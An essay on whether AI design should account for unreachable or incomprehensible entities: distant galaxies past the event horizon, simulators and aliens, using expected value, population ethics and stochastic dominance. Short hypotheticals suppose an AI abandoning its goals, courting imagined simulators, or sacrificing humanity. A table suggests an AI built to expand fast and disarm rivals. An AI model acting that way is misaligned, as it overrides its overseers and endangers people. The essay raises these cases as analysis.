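# Whether AI planning should consider entities we cannot understand or affect

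## What it means to be beyond our reach or beyond our understanding

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of its planning concerns the system itself, its users, and people who might misuse it. A less familiar question is whether planning should also consider entities that humans can never affect or could never understand. Examples include civilisations in galaxies too distant for any signal to reach and, if our world is a computer simulation, whoever runs the computer. The simplest answer is that designers should ignore all such entities, because nothing designers choose will affect them.

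AI designers face the question of whether to plan for entities beyond their reach or understanding because they may be setting goals for a system that outlasts them and acts far from Earth. *A few thoughts on a Friendly AGI*, a newcomer's first post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rough version of the reasoning. Suppose an AI far more capable than humans has the goal of protecting humanity. More colonies make extinction less likely, so the AI keeps founding them, with no obvious point at which to stop. Eventually it may run into another civilisation. It might wipe the aliens out if its goals treat them as raw material, or they might take its expansion for an act of war and wipe us out. The post concludes that designers should decide in advance how the AI is to treat aliens. It also raises, but doesn't answer, the question of whether designers should worry about living in a simulation. The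 step from "protect humanity" to limitless expansion is an assumption, and much of the rest is guesswork. But a designer who accepts even part of the reasoning has to plan for more than what designers will meet in their own lifetimes.

Discussions of entities "beyond us" often conflate three questions: whether we can affect the entity, whether it can affect us, and whether we can understand it. Our *causal reach* is the set of things our actions can physically affect, now or later. Most familiar things are within it and can affect us too, but it is easy to imagine influence that runs in only one direction. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Causal Reference*, describes a cosmos that the ancient Greeks might have found plausible, in which the Sun makes plants grow but nothing thrown from Earth can change the Sun. *One-way influence* means that an entity can affect us but we cannot affect it. Yudkowsky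 also imagines the reverse, shadow civilisations on his nose hairs whose world he wrecks whenever he sneezes, but who can never disturb a hair. Physicists have found no particles that move us but that we cannot move, though he sees no reason to rule them out in advance.

An *incomprehensible agent* is one whose aims, reasoning or actions we cannot understand. Incomprehensibility is a matter of degree and has little to do with distance. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that the universe contains infinitely many civilisations exactly like our own. If they are right, there are people we would understand perfectly but will never contact. Conversely, we might be unable to understand a machine in a nearby data centre, even though we could easily reach it.

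### How far our actions can reach

Nothing travels faster than light. In a universe of fixed size, a signal sent today would still reach any given galaxy eventually. But our universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so the space ahead of a signal keeps stretching as it travels. Beyond a certain distance, space stretches too fast for the signal ever to arrive. Cosmologists call that boundary the *event horizon*.

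Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out where it lies. He measures in comoving distance, which factors out the expansion, so that each galaxy keeps roughly the distance it has today. If *a*(*t*) is the scale of space at time *t* relative to its present scale, then light that sets out at time *t* can cover, in the whole of the future, a comoving distance of

$$r(t) = c\int_{t}^{\infty}\frac{dt'}{a(t')}$$

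In the standard model of cosmology, *a* eventually grows exponentially, so this integral is finite. For light that set out at the Big Bang, it is 62.9 billion light-years. That light has already covered 46.4 billion light-years, which is the radius of the observable universe. The remaining 16.5 billion light-years are the distance to the event horizon, the outer limit of our causal reach.

Ord estimates that the observable universe contains about 400 billion galaxies and that we could only ever affect about 20 billion of them, or fewer than 5 percent. About three more galaxies move out of our reach each year. In roughly 150 billion years, we will be able to reach only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies, including ours, that gravity holds together.

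A galaxy 20 billion light-years away is beyond the horizon, so nothing happening there now will ever affect Earth, and nothing we do now will ever affect it. Light from such a galaxy's past can still reach us, however. Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, points out that long-exposure photographs like the Hubble Deep Field mainly show galaxies that are already past the horizon. We see them by light that left them billions of years ago, and we will never see them as they are now. These galaxies are technically a mild case of one-way influence, because light from their early history has reached our telescopes but nothing we do will reach them.

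Practical reach is shorter than the limit set by light. A fleet that averages a tenth of light speed gets a tenth as far and so can reach only a thousandth of the volume. A craft that travels more than about 8.2 billion light-years can never return to Earth or send a report back, even if it reaches its destination. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that if a civilisation spreads at more than about 0.26 of light speed, signals from most of the volume it finally fills will never reach the home galaxy. Our distant colonies could end up like the creatures on the nose hair, with a history that we started but no way to affect us.

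All these figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, because, according to Davis, an event horizon exists only if it does. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that early results from DESI, a survey mapping almost 50 million galaxies, suggest that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, is weakening. The team puts the chance of a fluke at one in 50,000, but the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou says he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of a separate galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory either. The expansion is still accelerating for now, as *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported in June. If the acceleration died away for good, Ord writes, there would be no finite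 limit on the number of galaxies we could reach, although most matter might have decayed by the time anyone got there. Later findings could therefore overturn current cosmology's conclusion that some galaxies are forever out of our reach.

### Unreachable things can still be real

Yudkowsky argues that it makes sense to talk about things nobody will ever observe, which means we can't dismiss the whole question as senseless. His example is a spaceship that crosses the cosmological horizon, after which nobody will see it again. Many observations support the rule that matter does not vanish without a trace, and others show that people built and launched this ship. Together, they imply that the ship still exists. We can refer to this particular ship because a chain of causes leads to it from things we have observed.

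Yudkowsky contrasts this with a case in which the chain is missing. Suppose that our universe is a program, and that its programmer has added two hidden variables that change whenever a certain man sneezes and affect nothing else. The man thinks, "there is a variable that records my sneezes, and it now reads 1." Nothing makes his thought refer to one variable rather than the other, because neither has ever affected him. Yudkowsky doubts that such talk means anything.

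Galaxies past the horizon are in the same category as the spaceship, since they came out of the same Big Bang as our galaxy and, so far as anyone can tell, follow the same laws. In *Concluding Perspective*, Rees (2001) reaches a similar conclusion in small steps. Some galaxies are too faint for today's telescopes, and some are so far away that their light has yet to arrive. Light from others will never reach us, and he asks whether that makes them any less real than galaxies that come into view a trillion years from now. Simulators also pass Yudkowsky's test. If they exist, they are a cause of everything we experience, so the claim that they exist has a clear meaning whether or not it is true.

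The remaining dispute is about relevance. Two people can agree that a galaxy past the horizon is full of thinking beings and still disagree about whether an AI designer should consider them. The answer matters a great deal, if only because so much of the universe may lie beyond our reach. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, cites an estimate, at 99 percent confidence, that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part. On that figure, we can affect well under one percent of what exists.

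### Four cases

Galaxies past the horizon are the cleanest case, and one of them might contain a *distant superintelligence*: a mind far more capable than humans that did not arise on Earth and is out of contact with us. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "cosmic host", his name for whatever entities' preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence, might include such minds.)

Aliens who might one day meet us do not belong to the first case, though the two are easy to confuse. A civilisation 25 billion light-years away and Earth can do nothing to each other from now on, but its descendants and ours could meet at a point in between. For civilisations that begin expanding now, Ord puts the limit for such a meeting at 33.0 billion light-years, twice the distance to the event horizon. Those that began earlier could come from farther away. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing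 an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that almost any plausible sighting of an expanding civilisation would mean some limit on our own future expansion. We might not have much warning, since by Ord's reckoning a civilisation that spreads at half the speed of light has already come halfway to us when it first becomes visible.

Simulators need a longer introduction, because the reason for taking them seriously is an argument and not an observation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

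1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to reach a "posthuman" stage, with most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run significant numbers of detailed simulations of their own ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

Most of the work is arithmetic. Let *f*<sub>P</sub> be the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, *f*<sub>I</sub> the fraction of those with an interest in running ancestor-simulations, and *N* the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as a real history does, the fraction of people like us who live in simulations is

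$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P\, f_I\, N}{f_P\, f_I\, N + 1}$$

If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations of people like us, and each interested one runs a million, then the product of the three numbers is 100, and 100/101, or about 99 percent, of people like us live in simulations. Bostrom expects the number of simulations per interested civilisation to be enormous. He estimates that a single planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its power. With a number that large, almost all people like us live in simulations unless almost no civilisations become posthuman or almost none of those that do are interested.

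The argument also assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and that people with no evidence either way should set their credence that they live in a simulation equal to the fraction of people who do. Bostrom repeats in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the argument shows only that at least one of the three possibilities holds, not that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among them. The resulting one-in-three credence that we live in a simulation reflects ignorance more than evidence, and anyone who doubts that computers can be conscious will assign a much lower probability.

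If there are simulators, they could rewrite our memories or suspend the laws of physics, and Bostrom doubts that we can understand the ways of posthumans. But simulators may not be wholly outside our causal reach. Yudkowsky writes that "to observe something is to be affected by it", so a simulator who watches us is affected by what we do. We know nothing about who might be watching or why, though, so we don't know how to steer that effect.

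The last case is a superintelligence that humans build. It may become as hard to understand as any alien, but its makers decide what it is like before it runs, which nobody can do for the other entities.

| Case | Can we affect it? | Can it affect us? | Could we understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy past the event horizon | No | Only by light that left it long ago | Its physics, yes; any minds there, unknown |
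| Aliens who might one day meet us | Perhaps, much later | Perhaps, much later | Unknown |
| Simulators | Only through what they observe | Yes, at any time | Perhaps not |
| Superintelligence that humans build | Yes, most easily before it runs | Yes | Perhaps only in part |

### Expected value, and who is doing the planning

Planners who face uncertainty often compare options by *expected value*, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose that one safeguard is certain to save 80 lives, while another at the same price has a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The expected values are 80 and 100 lives, so a planner who goes by expected value buys the second. Counting a billion people who live past the event horizon would add a billion to both totals, and the second safeguard would still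 be ahead by 20. Leaving them out therefore doesn't change the choice, which is an instance of the principle called separability. A simulator, however, might react to the purchase. That reaction would be part of the outcome, so it goes into the sum with whatever probability the planner can defend.

"The planner" might mean the people who design an AI or the AI itself. The designers choose its training, goals and safeguards. The AI, once it is running, forms its own picture of the world and acts on it. The physical limits are nearly the same for both, since even a million years' delay would put only about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies out of range. But in practice, an AI might travel to places its designers will never see, and it might understand minds that baffle them.

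The AI may also take seriously what its designers chose to leave out. Even if they decide that simulators deserve no place in the plan, the AI could conclude that it is probably in a simulation and start trying to please whoever is running it. *A few thoughts on a Friendly AGI* gives a similar example that involves no remote beings. Designers tell an AI to protect conscious beings, but it notices the old philosophical problem that nobody can prove the existence of any mind but their own, and it stops protecting anyone. The example is shaky because the AI has to treat a lack of proof as disproof, and a commenter attacked the philosophy behind it at length. But an AI's beliefs are states of a machine on Earth, so its designers can test for them and try to correct them whether or not the simulators exist.

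## The argument for ignoring what we cannot affect

Galaxies past the event horizon make the best case for leaving something out of a plan, because nothing that we or they do from now on can affect the other. The argument for ignoring them is short:

1. We should judge a choice by the difference it makes to how good the world is.
2. Whatever lies beyond our causal reach is the same whichever option we take.
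3. So it cannot make one option better than another.
4. So people who design AI can ignore it when they choose between designs.

The argument applies to any distant superintelligence and also to the past, which we cannot affect either. It doesn't assume that distant beings lack moral importance. A planner can value a happy life beyond our causal reach exactly as much as one in the next street and still leave it out, because it counts equally in favour of every option.

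Let *V*(*a*) be the value that an act *a* produces within our reach, and let *B* be the *background value*, the value of everything in the world that the choice leaves unchanged. Then for any two acts *a* and *a*′,

$$V(a) + B > V(a') + B \iff V(a) > V(a')$$

Suppose one AI design is worth 10 and another is worth 7. If the rest of the universe is worth nothing, the totals are 10 and 7. If it is worth a million, they are 1,000,010 and 1,000,007. If it is so full of misery that it is worth minus a million, they are −999,990 and −999,993. The better design is ahead by 3 every time, so the planner doesn't need to know the background value *B*. Uncertainty about *B* doesn't matter either to a planner who goes by expected value, since the expected value of *B* is added to both totals and cancels.

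### The Egyptology objection

The best support for the argument comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds in which different people exist. According to average utilitarianism, a world is as good as the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. McMahan pointed out in a 1981 review essay in the journal *Ethics* that, on this view, whether a couple should have a child would depend partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. He found it hard to see why that should be relevant. Derek Parfit later made the same objection using ancient Egyptians, and it became known as the "Egyptology objection."

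Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, applies the same intuition to distant galaxies and turns it into a principle, Separability for Outcomes. An outcome here is a complete history of the world. Write *X* ⊕ *Z* for an outcome that contains everything morally significant in *X* together with everything morally significant in *Z*. Then for any outcomes *X*, *Y* and *Z*,

$$X \succeq Y \iff X \oplus Z \succeq Y \oplus Z$$

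where ≽ means "is at least as good as". If *X* and *Y* are the histories of our part of the universe under two AI designs, and *Z* is the history of everything past the horizon, the principle allows us to compare the designs without looking at *Z*.

Wilkinson combines separability with four assumptions: only people's welfare matters to how good a world is, a world with one person in it is better if that person is better off, it doesn't matter which person has which level of welfare, and the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. Together, these imply that the value of a combined outcome is the sum of the values of its parts. So anyone who thinks the Stone Age is irrelevant to whether we should have children already accepts most of what the cancellation requires.

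### Four hidden assumptions

The subtraction works only if all of the following hold:

- **Value adds up.** The value of the world is the value of the part we affect plus the value of the rest.
- **The background is independent of our choice.** This could fail if a distant mind reasons so much like us that its choices go along with ours.
- **Our payoffs do not depend on the background.** This could fail if a simulator would reward one design and punish another.
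- **We are neutral about risk to the total.** We rank uncertain options by the expected total, with no extra weight on avoiding bad totals.

Independence can also fail without physical influence or correlation, because on some theories of welfare people are better off when their desires come true, whether or not they find out. Wilkinson mentions an ancient Roman general who wanted candles lit in his tomb long after his death. On such a theory, lighting one today makes his life go better, even though we can't causally affect him. The same would hold for a civilisation past the horizon that wanted minds everywhere to be free. Most people will doubt that our treatment of machines on Earth could improve the lives of aliens who never hear of it, but a planner who accepts this theory of welfare can't rely on premise 2.

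The assumptions of additivity and risk neutrality concern what the planner values, so they can fail even for a galaxy that has no connection with us.

### When value does not add up

Suppose ten people are alive, each with a welfare of 5, and a couple could have a child with a welfare of 6. If nobody else ever lives, the child raises average welfare from 5 to 5.09. Now add 90 ancient people with a welfare of 8. The average is 7.70 without the child and 7.68 with it, so on the average view having the child makes the world worse. If the ancient people had a welfare of 2 instead, the child would raise the average again, from 2.30 to 2.34. The three cases differ only in whether the ancient people existed and how well off they were.

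McMahan gives an example in which considering the past reverses the choice between two policies. One policy adds 100,000 people, each with a welfare of 5, and the other adds 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 50. Everyone else has a welfare of 1. The table shows the resulting averages.

| Who else counts | Add 100,000 people at 5 | Add 1,000 people at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 living people | 4.64 | 5.45 |
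| 10,000 living and 1,000,000 past people | 1.36 | 1.05 |

A planner should add the small, very happy group if only the living count, but the large one if the dead count too.

Defenders of the average view could reply that we should average only over people we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, object that this gives up the most attractive reason for caring about consequences, which is to make the world as a whole better. It also puts planners with the same values in conflict. In their example, an earlier planner creates either one person with a welfare of 0, who will be dead when a later planner acts, or one person with a welfare of −1, who will live after the later planner acts. The later planner then creates either three people with a welfare of 5 or one person with a welfare of 6.

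If the earlier planner picks the person at 0, the later planner can disregard that person and will create the single person at 6, so the average over the earlier planner's future is 3. If the earlier planner picks the person at −1, the later planner has to count that person and does best to create three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. The earlier planner therefore chooses to create the more miserable person. Both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome, since that gives an average of 3.75 by the earlier planner's count and 5 by the later one's.

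So restricting the average is costly, but a very large background makes the restriction less necessary. Suppose that our choice leaves *N* beings unaffected, with an average welfare of *m*. Adding *n* people with an average welfare of *w* changes the overall average by

$$\frac{n\,(w-m)}{N+n}$$

If *N* is far larger than *n*, the denominator is almost the same for every option, and the ranking depends only on *n*(*w* − *m*). That is a sum over the people we affect, with a fixed amount *m* subtracted for each life. Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism converges on this additive view as the background grows, and that several other non-additive theories also converge on additive ones. In McMahan's example, *m* is 1 when the dead are included, so the large group scores 100,000 × 4 = 400,000 and the small one 1,000 × 49 = 49,000.

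The real background population may be big enough for the argument to apply. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have died since the dinosaurs disappeared, compared with fewer than 10<sup>10</sup> humans alive today. If a mouse counts for only a fiftieth of a human, the figure for mammals is still about 10<sup>16</sup>. But all the animals in Earth's history are far fewer than the 10<sup>52</sup> lives that Bostrom thinks an interstellar civilisation could support. The background would have to include many alien civilisations to outnumber those lives, and Tarsney and Thomas admit that this is speculation.

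Even in the limit, planners who hold the average view cannot ignore distant beings entirely, because *m* is those beings' average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas think that *m* is close to zero, and perhaps slightly negative, if most of the background consists of small animals that die young. If it consists mainly of advanced aliens, *m* could be anything. A future human with a welfare of 5 makes the world better if *m* is 0 and worse if *m* is 8. An average utilitarian therefore has to guess how well the aliens live to judge whether a huge human future is worth securing, whereas someone who adds up welfare does not.

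### When planners dislike risk

A planner can accept that the world's total value is the sum of the value of its parts and still be cautious about that total. One way to model this caution is to maximise the expected square root of the total, so that each extra unit of value counts for less than the one before.

Suppose that this planner must choose between a design that is certain to produce 4 units of value and one that has a 50 percent chance of producing 10 and otherwise produces nothing. With a background of 0, the certain design scores √4 = 2 and the gamble scores half of √10, or 1.58. The planner takes the certain 4. With a background of 100, the certain design scores √104 = 10.198, while the gamble scores

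$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{110} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{100} = 10.244$$

Now the planner takes the gamble. The square-root curve is steep near zero but almost straight between 100 and 110, so the risk matters little to a planner who starts from 100. The preference switches at a background of 2.25, where both options score 2.5. A risk-neutral planner would take the gamble at any background, because its expected value is 5 and the other option's is 4, but the cautious planner needs to know whether the rest of the universe is worth more than 2.25.

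Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, treats this as a new version of the Egyptology objection. He proposes Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known value to every outcome of two gambles should never change their ranking. The square-root rule violates this principle, but some cautious rules satisfy it. If the planner scores a total *x* as −*e*<sup>−0.2*x*</sup>, the certain 4 beats the gamble by −0.449 to −0.568 when the background is 0. Adding a background *b* multiplies both scores by *e*<sup>−0.2*b*</sup>, so the certain 4 wins at every known background. A planner could also apply the square root only to the difference its act makes, rather than to the total. Under either rule, the planner's caution no longer seems to depend on distant galaxies.

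But nobody knows how much value distant galaxies contain, and this uncertainty matters even when no particular amount would.

### Why uncertainty about the background matters

One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney's example in *Exceeding Expectations* is a coin toss with two tickets, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $2 on tails. The tails ticket dominates, even though it pays nothing on heads, because both tickets have the same chance of paying at least $1 and only the tails ticket can pay $2. Almost every theory of rational choice, including those that permit strong aversion to risk, forbids choosing a dominated option.

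Taken on their own, the certain 4 and the half chance of 10 don't dominate each other. The certain option is more likely to reach 4 and the gamble is more likely to reach 10. Now add a background whose value is uncertain. Suppose that it follows a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and falls off exponentially on both sides, centred on 0 with a scale of 20. Half of the probability then lies between about −14 and 14. These are the chances that the total value of the world reaches various levels:

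| Total of at least | With the certain 4 | With the half chance of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 94.5% | 94.6% |
| 0 | 59.1% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 10 | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| 40 | 8.3% | 9.0% |

The gamble is more likely to reach each level in the table, and each level between and beyond those, so it now dominates.

To see why, we can pick any level *x*. Switching from the certain 4 to the gamble helps if the gamble wins and the background lies between *x* − 10 and *x* − 4. It hurts if the gamble loses and the background lies between *x* − 4 and *x*. Winning and losing are equally likely, so switching helps overall if the first band holds more probability than the second. The first band is 6 units wide and the second is 4. The second could hold more only if the probability rose steeply from one band to the next, which never happens in a wide, gently sloping distribution.

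Tarsney proves that this happens quite generally. Whenever one option has a higher expected value than another, it will come to dominate if the background is uncertain enough. His result needs several conditions:

- The value of the option and the value of the background add up, and the background is statistically independent both of the choice and of how the chosen option turns out.
- The background distribution has thick tails, which means that the probability of extreme totals falls off no faster than exponentially. The familiar bell curve falls off too fast.
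- The background is widely spread compared with what is at stake in the choice.
- The higher expected value doesn't rest on too small a probability of an enormous payoff.

How wide the spread must be depends on the gamble. Tarsney compares an option's expected upside with its expected downside. In the example, the upside is 6 units at a probability of one half, or 3, and the downside is 4 units at one half, or 2. The ratio is 1.5. The gamble is sure to dominate if the background density never changes by as much as that ratio over the 10 units that separate the best result from the worst. For a Laplace distribution, this means a scale above 24.7. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a sharper test. Let *D* be what the planner gains or loses by switching to the gamble, here +6 or −4, and find the number *R* for which

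$$E\left[e^{-D/R}\right] = 1$$

Their theorem implies that the gamble dominates if the Laplace scale is at least *R*, which is about 12.2 here. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz discovered the phenomenon independently of Tarsney and showed in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) that it requires thick tails.

Tarsney imagines an act with a 50 percent chance of costing one life and some smaller chance of saving two. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving two is above 25 percent. If the planner is 95 percent sure that the background is within 500 lives of zero, the act dominates doing nothing once that chance is above 25.2 percent. A cautious planner can therefore disagree with a risk-neutral one only when the chance is between 25 and 25.2 percent. If the act might instead save 2,000 lives, its expected value is positive above a 0.025 percent chance, but it dominates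 only above 0.3 percent, which is about twelve times higher.

Our actual uncertainty about the universe's value is far wider than 500 lives. Tarsney argues that the middle half of the distribution over that value must span at least the value of a billion lives, because we know so little about how many beings there are or whether their lives are good. He also argues that the tails are thick. One physically motivated way of assigning probabilities to the size of a finite universe makes the probability density of a volume *V* proportional to *V*<sup>−5/3</sup>, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. A planner who gives even slight credence to one thick-tailed distribution has thick tails overall.

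### Should distant galaxies affect a rational choice?

Tarsney has a reply for cautious planners who might think this is a trick because the galaxies are still unaffected. He imagines Methuselah, the only conscious being in his universe, who must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10 percent chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Then Methuselah learns that a box will afterwards add or subtract a random number of happy years, with a Laplace scale of 10,000. He can no longer be sure of the 100 years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any total he hopes for. Tarsney concludes that Methuselah should now gamble, and that uncertainty about distant galaxies works the same way as the box for someone who cares about the total value of the world.

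Many people don't think this way about money. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was over $10 million, in which 71 percent turned down a hypothetical bet with even odds of winning $550 or losing $500. Ordinary swings in their investments would have been enough for accepting the bet to dominate refusing it. Mu and colleagues conclude that such people either choose dominated options or practise *narrow framing*, which means judging a gamble separately from the other risks they face. The planner who takes the square root only of the difference an act makes is also framing narrowly. This lets the planner remain both cautious and indifferent to distant galaxies, but it sometimes means choosing the option that is less likely to reach any given total.

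Wilkinson instead finds it absurd that uncertainty about unaffected things should change anyone's choice. His example is the ancient civilisation of the Indus Valley. Suppose a planner would take the certain 4 if they knew the Indus Valley's value, whatever it was, but takes the gamble while that value is unknown. After years of excavation, the planner would switch back to the certain 4 no matter what the diggers found. Since the planner knows this in advance, there seems to be no reason to wait for the excavation. Nobody can excavate a galaxy past the horizon, so the planner would never face the reversal there, but the reasoning is just as odd.

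His remedy is a version of separability for uncertain options. If the value of some part of the world is statistically independent of our options, adding it should not change their ranking. Stochastic dominance ranks the gamble higher when the uncertain background is present, so by separability the gamble must also be better when the background is absent. The same reasoning works for almost any pair of options with different expected values, so planners end up risk-neutral. The Egyptology intuition, when extended to uncertain options, therefore supports the last of the four assumptions as well as the first. The drawback is fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good beats any modest good for certain. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, reaches risk neutrality without appealing to distant worlds. He argues that, over a long series of decisions, nearly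 everyone would prefer a policy of maximising expected value.

Tarsney and Wilkinson disagree about whether unreachable things can bear on a rational choice, but in ordinary cases both recommend taking the option with the higher expected value. This advice does not depend on who lives in distant galaxies. For Tarsney's argument, the planner needs to know only that the uncertainty about them is wide and thick-tailed.

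The background can't be subtracted from both sides if its value is infinite or undefined. If Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin are right that there are infinitely many civilisations, the background may have no finite value, and infinity plus 10 is no greater than infinity plus 7. Even if the universe is finite, its expected volume is infinite if the probability density of a volume *V* is proportional to *V*<sup>−5/3</sup>, and the expected background may then be infinite or undefined. The natural fix is to take the difference between the options in each possible universe before averaging. The design worth 10 always beats the one worth 7 by 3, so the average difference is 3 even if neither total has an average. For infinite populations, Tarsney and Thomas similarly suggest comparing only the finite parts in which they differ. Comparing options this way fits premise 1, which is about differences, but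 it is an extra rule that doesn't follow from the arithmetic of totals.

### Which AI design choices this affects

Most decisions in AI safety are the same under all these views. Whether to test a model for deception or restrict its internet access depends on what would happen to people we can affect. The average view gives unusual answers only when the options differ in how many people ever live, because with a fixed number of people, the option with the higher total also has the higher average.

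Caution about risk comes up more often. Take the earlier choice between saving 80 lives for certain and a one in ten chance of saving 1,000. A cautious team might well buy the first safeguard. But by Mu and colleagues' test, the second dominates if uncertainty about the rest of the universe has a Laplace scale of about 2,000 lives. Tarsney's conservative estimate of that scale is hundreds of thousands of times larger. If the team cares about the total value of the world, it has a strong reason to buy the second safeguard, even though the safeguard will never affect anything past the horizon.

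The result is weakest for the decisions that worry AI safety researchers most, those that slightly change the probability of human extinction. Suppose a team can either save 100 lives for certain or reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion. By Tarsney's estimate, the second option is likely to dominate only if the middle half of the background distribution spans well over 10<sup>11</sup> lives. He thinks a spread that wide is plausible but open to dispute. If the reduction were one in 10<sup>30</sup>, the spread would have to be vastly wider, and a cautious team could reasonably save the 100 lives.

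Tarsney and Thomas show that, when the background population is large enough, an average utilitarian cares about extinction in proportion to the number of lives lost, provided those lives would have been better than the background average. This removes much of the disagreement with total utilitarians about how much the size of the future matters. Average utilitarianism might otherwise seem to give size little weight, since doubling the number of equally happy people doesn't double the average.

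Designers have the most control when they choose the AI's own goals. Suppose they tell a powerful AI to maximise the average welfare of all conscious beings. Before founding a colony, the AI would have a reason to estimate how happy aliens are, and if the estimate was high, it could conclude that a thriving human colony would make the universe worse. If they tell it to maximise the square root of total value, how much risk it takes would depend on its beliefs about galaxies it can never visit. An AI that adds up the expected differences its actions make would have neither problem. Designers who want an AI to disregard unreachable beings therefore have to give it goals under which those beings cancel out when it compares actions.

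## Entities that can affect us although we cannot affect them

Something we cannot affect can still make one of our options better than another if it affects us. In the Greek cosmos that Yudkowsky imagines, no farmer can affect the Sun, but a farmer who ignores it and sows at midwinter loses the crop. The Sun is the same whenever the farmer sows, and it still makes spring the better choice. The argument for ignoring what we cannot affect therefore fails for such entities, because it relies on the premise that whatever is the same under every option cannot make one option better than another.

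Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a hostile fleet will arrive, and nobody can prevent it. If it arrived, we would lose 100 units of value without a shelter and 20 with one. Building the shelter uses 0.5 units whether or not the fleet arrives. The table shows the losses.

| | Event happens (1%) | No event (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build no shelter | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Build a shelter | 20.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

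The shelter gains 0.3 in expectation, although it does nothing to make the event less likely. More generally, if the event has probability *p* and preparing for it cuts the loss from *L* to *L*′ at a cost of *c*, preparing is worthwhile when

$$p\,(L - L') > c$$

Here the shelter saves 80 units if the event happens, so it pays for itself at any probability above 0.625 percent.

Now suppose that the fleet would destroy the shelter too, so that its arrival causes a loss of 100 whether or not we build one. The shelter then wastes 0.5 whether or not the fleet comes, and the planner doesn't need to know how likely the fleet is. More generally, a planner loses nothing by ignoring an entity if no available option does better, compared with the alternatives, when the entity exists than when it doesn't. If some option does, the planner still has to check that the advantage is large and likely enough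 to justify choosing it.

An entity can pass the test even if we can't protect ourselves from it. *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (Saad, 2023) makes this point about the risk that simulators will shut our world down. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent a year and we can't change it. The chance that our world lasts another thousand years is then 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent. A project that would yield 100 units in a thousand years has an expected value of 37, so a project that yields 50 now is better. Without the simulators, the slower project would be better. It would also be better if the risk were only one in a million a year, because our world would then have a 99.9 percent chance of lasting the thousand years.

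### How an AI from Earth could meet other civilisations

Influence between us and distant aliens might one day run both ways. Until then we can only prepare, as with the shelter. The first to meet them would probably be an expanding AI from Earth. *A few thoughts on a Friendly AGI* goes through what such an AI might find and what its designers should do in each case:

| What is out there | What designers should do |
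|---|---|
| No other advanced life | Nothing in particular |
| Advanced life that doesn't expand | Consider being kind to it |
| Civilisations that haven't built powerful AI yet, or expanding AIs that we can't see yet | Build an AI that can expand fast and disarm rivals |
| A dominant power or community that tolerates only harmless or safe newcomers | Build an AI that can deal safely with aliens, or risk destruction |

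Only the last two rows clearly pass the test, and they call for conflicting plans. A dominant power would want to stop an AI that expands fast and disarms its rivals. Designers would have to judge which situation is more likely, or build an AI that can find out which one it is in before committing to a plan.

An AI that values all civilisations equally could also be dangerous to us. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that humans will evade its controls and build a rival AI that destroys 10,000 alien civilisations. The expected loss is ten civilisations, so the AI might sacrifice ours to prevent it. The post therefore suggests giving priority to humans and Earth's biosphere, with some weight for everyone else. But alien designers could use the same reasoning to favour their own species, and the two AIs would then have to settle the conflict between the priorities their designers gave them.

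How soon any of this might matter depends on how common expanding civilisations are. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared very early. If advanced life requires *n* improbable "hard steps", such as the origin of life, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Most advanced life should therefore appear late, on long-lived planets. By their calculation, over 99 percent of it should appear after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and habitable planets last less than 50 billion years.

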